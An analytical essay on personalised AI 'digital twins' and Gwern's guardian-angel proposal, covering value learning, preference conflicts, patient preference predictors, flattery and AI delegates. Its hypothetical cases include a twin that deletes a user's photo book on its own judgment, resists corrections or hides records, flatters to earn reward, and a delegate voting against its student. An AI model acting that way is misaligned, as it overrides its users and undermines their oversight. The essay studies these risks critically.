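Gwern holds that a guardian angel would be trustworthy because it is "by definition" allied with its user and shares the user's values and goals. Gwern thinks your personality, values and preferences make you yourself, not your memories or your body, so you could trust a model that captured all of them as much as you trust yourself. The term "digital twin" encourages similar trust. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* points out that engineers use the term for computational models that mirror a physical system precisely.

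Defining a "guardian angel" as a model that shares its user's values doesn't show that the adapter trained on the pharmacist's messages is one. Accurate prediction is some evidence that it is, but it's not conclusive, since a good con artist can predict his victims without sharing their values.

When it's unclear what the user wants, Gwern suggests asking the user and training the model on the reply. This is an example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person's preferences define the agent's goal, and the agent starts out unsure what they are but can ask before it acts. The model would handle more than 99% of decisions alone. Gwern doesn't expect to prevent value drift, a gradual change in what the model pursues, but thinks it only has to stay slow enough not to matter within one human lifetime. Gwern accepts that this doesn't solve the alignment of AI in general.

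If the twin made 1,000 decisions a day, 99% autonomy would leave the pharmacist a manageable ten questions. But the twin asks only when it is uncertain. Gwern suggests measuring uncertainty by training several models and seeing where they disagree. If they all train on the same forty texts sent at five o'clock, they will all confidently predict a refusal, even on an evening when her daughters are away. Suppose 1% of the 990 decisions the twin makes without asking are wrong, or about ten a day. If she checks five of the 990 at random each day, she will find a mistake about once every three weeks.

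### Preferences about oneself

Readers who discussed Gwern's essay online in 2026 objected that a copied preference may be about the wrong person. The pharmacist wants to be at home with her daughters herself, not to have just any mother there. If training copies her preferences along with the word "I", the result depends on whom "I" refers to when a model uses it.

| Her preference | If "I" still means her | If "I" means the twin |
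|---|---|---|
| "I want to be with the girls in the evening" | The twin keeps her evenings free | The twin seeks the girls' company for itself |
| "I don't want people reading my messages" | The twin protects her messages | The twin hides its own records from her |
| "I'd like to be in charge for once" | The twin helps her apply for promotion | The twin resists her corrections |

The best reply is that her messages make it fairly clear that "I" means her. The word appears with her name, her address and her bank account, so a model that continues the messages as she would will send "my" wages to her account. This works as long as the model acts as though it were her. It's less reassuring when the situation makes it obvious that she and the twin are separate, for example when she wants to replace the twin with a newer one. Her messages contain nothing about that, except perhaps how she feels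 about losing her own job.

A developer could train the model on text that refers to her by name, so that it learns to get things for her. This would give up part of the idea of emulating her, but the resulting assistant would know her preferences very well and seems safer to build. In either case, researchers should test the model on choices where she gains and the twin loses, such as whether to reduce the twin's access to her accounts.

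### What she will do and what she would endorse

One critic of the proposal imagined a model that deletes a project because its user was going to abandon it anyway. Say the pharmacist has a half-finished photo book of her daughters on her laptop. She hasn't opened it for a year, and the disk is nearly full. Her twin predicts that she will never finish the book and deletes it.

Part of the mistake is ignoring the stakes. If the free space is worth 1 to her, the finished book would be worth 100, and there is a 5% chance she would finish it, then deleting the unfinished book gains her 1 but loses her 5 on average. Even certainty that she would never finish it wouldn't make the deletion right, because she might like having it there or want to be the one who gives it up. A prediction of what will happen if the decision stays with her doesn't show that she would approve of the outcome or that she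 has let anyone else decide.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt analysed this kind of approval using second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Suppose two addicts both want a drug and take it, but one wishes he didn't want it and the other is content to want it. A model trained only on what they do would learn the same thing about each of them, though only the second would approve of its helping him get the drug. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) summarises Frankfurt's view as being that people create their true selves by endorsing some desires at the expense of others.

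Other philosophers appeal to idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. In Peter Railton's version, the better-informed self considers what the actual person should want in their position. This suits a digital twin well, because the advice is still for the actual person. A fully informed pharmacist would have no reason to read about care homes, but she would want her actual self to read about them. However, nobody can observe the ideal self. Someone has to decide what counts as thinking clearly, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions like this can't be inferred from behaviour.

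A person's wishes can also conflict. Gwern's readers raised the case of someone addicted to betting on sport. Her twin could look for better odds or help her stop. Asking her which she wants doesn't settle it if she wants odds on Saturday, just before the match, and wants the site blocked on Sunday. A model trained on both answers may only learn to give her whichever she wants that day.

Training a model on two opposed preferences can at least teach it to follow either one. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models, though not personal adapters, on dilemmas between opposed preferences, such as taking and avoiding risks. After training on one side only, a model with 3 billion weights picked the best option for that side 85% of the time and for the other side 35% of the time. Training on both sides together raised these figures to 88% and 82%.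 But the researchers told the model which preference to follow each time, so the method doesn't show which of the gambler's wishes should take priority.

Asking her about the conflict would help: "When you ask me for odds on a Saturday, what should I do?" If she says on several calm days that the adapter should refuse, and is glad afterwards when it does, she probably endorses the refusal. The case is harder for someone who is losing their faith or thinking of leaving a marriage, because they may now need to escape their own earlier request to "keep me committed." A rule the person can cancel after a day's delay seems safer than one they can't cancel.

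### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Medical ethicists have argued over the same distinction in the debate about the P4, the proposed model of an incapacitated patient's treatment choices. The original proposal, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, promised more accurate predictions of patients' "first-order" treatment preferences. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that the P4 should instead identify treatments consistent with the patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have chosen something else. For example, they think that if a patient refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles, doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous medicine for that reason once the patient can no longer decide.

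This is a better target, but much harder to train for. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting the refusals in the patient's record, so someone has to judge that the fear was an obstacle and not a value. If the patient had refused blood transfusions for religious reasons, most people would judge that the refusals reflected a value.

It is also harder to test. The usual method is to ask people who can still make their own decisions what they would choose in imagined scenarios, and compare their answers with the predictions. A prototype that other researchers built with different machine-learning methods scored up to 70.6%, about as well as relatives usually do. A model that correctly discounted the fear of needles would score lower on such a test if the patient said they would refuse.

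Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, argue that even a very accurate prediction has less authority than a decision the patient made. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called written instructions for future care "performative, not merely evidentiary". Writing such instructions is a way of deciding, much as signing a contract is a way of agreeing. A prediction is only evidence of what someone would have decided, which is also why the twin should not have deleted the photo book.

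Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, similarly argues that respecting someone's autonomy means more than satisfying their preferences. Earp and colleagues agree, but they still have a strong practical case for predicting patients' preferences, because many patients leave no instructions and relatives misjudge their wishes about a third of the time. In those cases, an imperfect prediction may be better than nothing.

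*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* proposes a system that would search the patient's messages and show relatives the relevant statements word for word, with the date and context, sorted into those for and against a treatment. Training a model on the messages can lose this context, such as whether a remark about ventilators was a joke. Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 could also give reasons, such as an email in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain condition. But a fine-tuned model can make up an email, as Deng's adapters made up facts about their users, so the relatives would still have to find the original.

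### Is the persona only a thin layer?

A P4 might also fall back on the views most common in the base model's training data while using the patient's favourite phrases. Gwern's readers similarly suspect that any persona is a thin layer over a model that will continue whatever text it is given, so an attacker who wrote the right text could still make the model abandon the persona.

Gwern speculates that a persona trained into the weights would resist such attacks because, like a person, it would read an instruction in an email without taking it as a command. Earp and colleagues regard falling back on the base model as a technical problem that depends on how many layers developers train and for how long. Work by Slocum and colleagues gives some support to the idea that training can change a model more or less deeply. The false beliefs they trained into models usually survived argument, unless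 the model had learned them as a pretence.

More training can't add information that's missing from the data, though. On a subject the pharmacist never wrote about, her adapter would probably give a typical mother's answer in the pharmacist's voice. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes something similar on Moltbook, a social network where people's AI agents post. Nothing ensures that an agent's posts match its owner's opinions, and the agents' exchanges mostly reflect their training data.

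### Advice, agreement and flattery

A personal model could also show someone where their conduct departs from their values, instead of acting for them. Giubilini and colleagues propose a fine-tuned moral adviser called iSAGE, which remains hypothetical. In their example, Alex cares deeply about her family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE would detect from her calendar and email that she was visiting home less often, suggest video calls, and prompt her to consider whether she meant to put her career first. It would also give its reasoning and a confidence level, so that she could disagree.

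A model trained only to predict Alex would learn that she now visits less and would plan accordingly. To be useful as an adviser, iSAGE has to treat that change as a possible mistake, so it must keep a record of what she endorsed separate from its forecast of what she will do. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that this could backfire, since an environmentalist who learns how badly she has lived up to her ideals might give up on them.

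Flattery is a risk for both kinds of model. If developers reward a twin when its user approves of its answers, it can earn the reward by agreeing with her. Defenders of emulation can reasonably reply that the first round of training rewards a model for predicting someone's text, not for pleasing them. A model trained on the pharmacist's private messages isn't rewarded for flattering her, and if she is hard on herself, its output will reflect that. This defense is weaker once the twin starts training on her replies to its own suggestions, because people accept suggestions when they are tired or when the wording is persuasive, and each acceptance counts as evidence of what she wants. Giubilini and colleagues mention the related worry that a personal model could steer how someone develops and so make its own predictions come true.

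Even a twin that never flatters makes a poor second opinion. Suppose the pharmacist is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions, and so is a friend whose mistakes are independent of hers. When the two agree, they are right about 84% of the time:

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84

If her twin copies her judgment perfectly, it will always agree with her. That may make her more confident even though she is still right only 70% of the time.

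Delegating choices to the twin may also keep a person from forming some of the values it is supposed to copy. Giubilini and colleagues argue that people's values come partly from the choices they make, and people often form a preference only when they face a choice. If the twin decides about the care home, the pharmacist may never work out what she thinks she owes her mother.

### When the twin starts to act

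Gwern wants a guardian angel's work to be like its user's but of higher quality. Critics reply that achieving this higher quality would require solving nearly all of the alignment problem, because it means making an emulated person much smarter while keeping it loyal to the original and leaving its values intact.

Gwern may be able to avoid this if better work just means more work, such as reading forty inspection reports on care homes when the pharmacist would have read three. Gwern is aiming for a hundredfold increase in productivity, which would mean up to three essays a day with about 160 minutes to check each, and doesn't expect a guardian angel to oversee millions of superintelligent systems. This is reasonable for work the user can check, but it helps less when the twin uses the extra effort to search for whatever its model of the user's preferences rates highest.

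Suppose the twin rates 1,000 job adverts out of 10. For 999 of them, its rating is within half a point of hers, and she would give none of those jobs more than 8. The remaining job is advertised as "family-friendly", so the twin gives it a 9, but she would give it a 2 because of the nights on call. On randomly chosen adverts, the twin's average error is about half a point at most. But when she asks it for the best job, it picks the one it got wrong. A longer search gives it more chances to find such a mistake, so accuracy on typical choices is poor evidence of accuracy on the choices an optimiser will make.

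Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a 2026 experiment in which Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall had thirty students build AI delegates to vote for them. The students had already voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that Hall would test the delegates against their answers. Each student then discussed their views with a model, which saved those views in a file for the delegate's prompt. The delegates were not fine-tuned. They matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Two delegates matched all ten votes. One of those students had asked the model for the questions it predicted she would find hardest, and the other had told it to argue with him.

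A week later, the delegates met in a simulated legislature to vote on the three most divisive proposals. Each had 100 tokens to buy other delegates' votes, and the students could watch but not intervene. One delegate voted against all of its student's preferences and gave no clear reason. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. A third sold its vote on the issue its student cared about least and spent the tokens on issues he cared about more. The student thought this was exactly what he would have wanted.

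Ordinary inaccuracy could explain the delegate that opposed its student on all three votes. If each delegate had a 38% chance of getting any vote wrong, independently of its other votes, the chance of getting all three wrong would be 0.38³, or about 5.5%, which is one or two students in a class of thirty. The other two cases are more informative about delegation. The students had mostly told their delegates what they thought about each issue, not how strongly they felt or what they would trade away. Testing votes one at a time couldn't reveal that this information was missing. This was a single run with a small model and worthless tokens, so the particular failures may not recur.

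The students were also unsure what they thought about many of the issues. Hall quotes Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his industry. A delegate has to use judgment where its user has no settled view, but that judgment may come from the base model. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes an earlier delegate of Hall's that voted as he would have until he altered the proposal's text.

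Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. Imagine a twin that manages the pharmacist's diary and has a 1% chance of going wrong on any day that resembles its training data. If each mistake affected only one day, she could expect 0.3 bad days in a month of thirty. But if the first mistake creates a situation unlike anything in her messages, such as a promise to work every Thursday, and the twin then handles every later day badly too, she can expect about 4.2:

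30 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99³⁰) ≈ 4.2

Gwern's plan addresses this well by drawing on DAgger, a method in which an expert gives the right response in situations the learner has got itself into, and the learner trains on those responses. The pharmacist would correct the Thursday promise, and the twin would learn how to get out of such promises as well as avoid them. This works when she notices the problem and can still undo it. Before making a decision she can't reverse, such as selling her mother's house, the twin would have to ask her, however confident it was about her answer.
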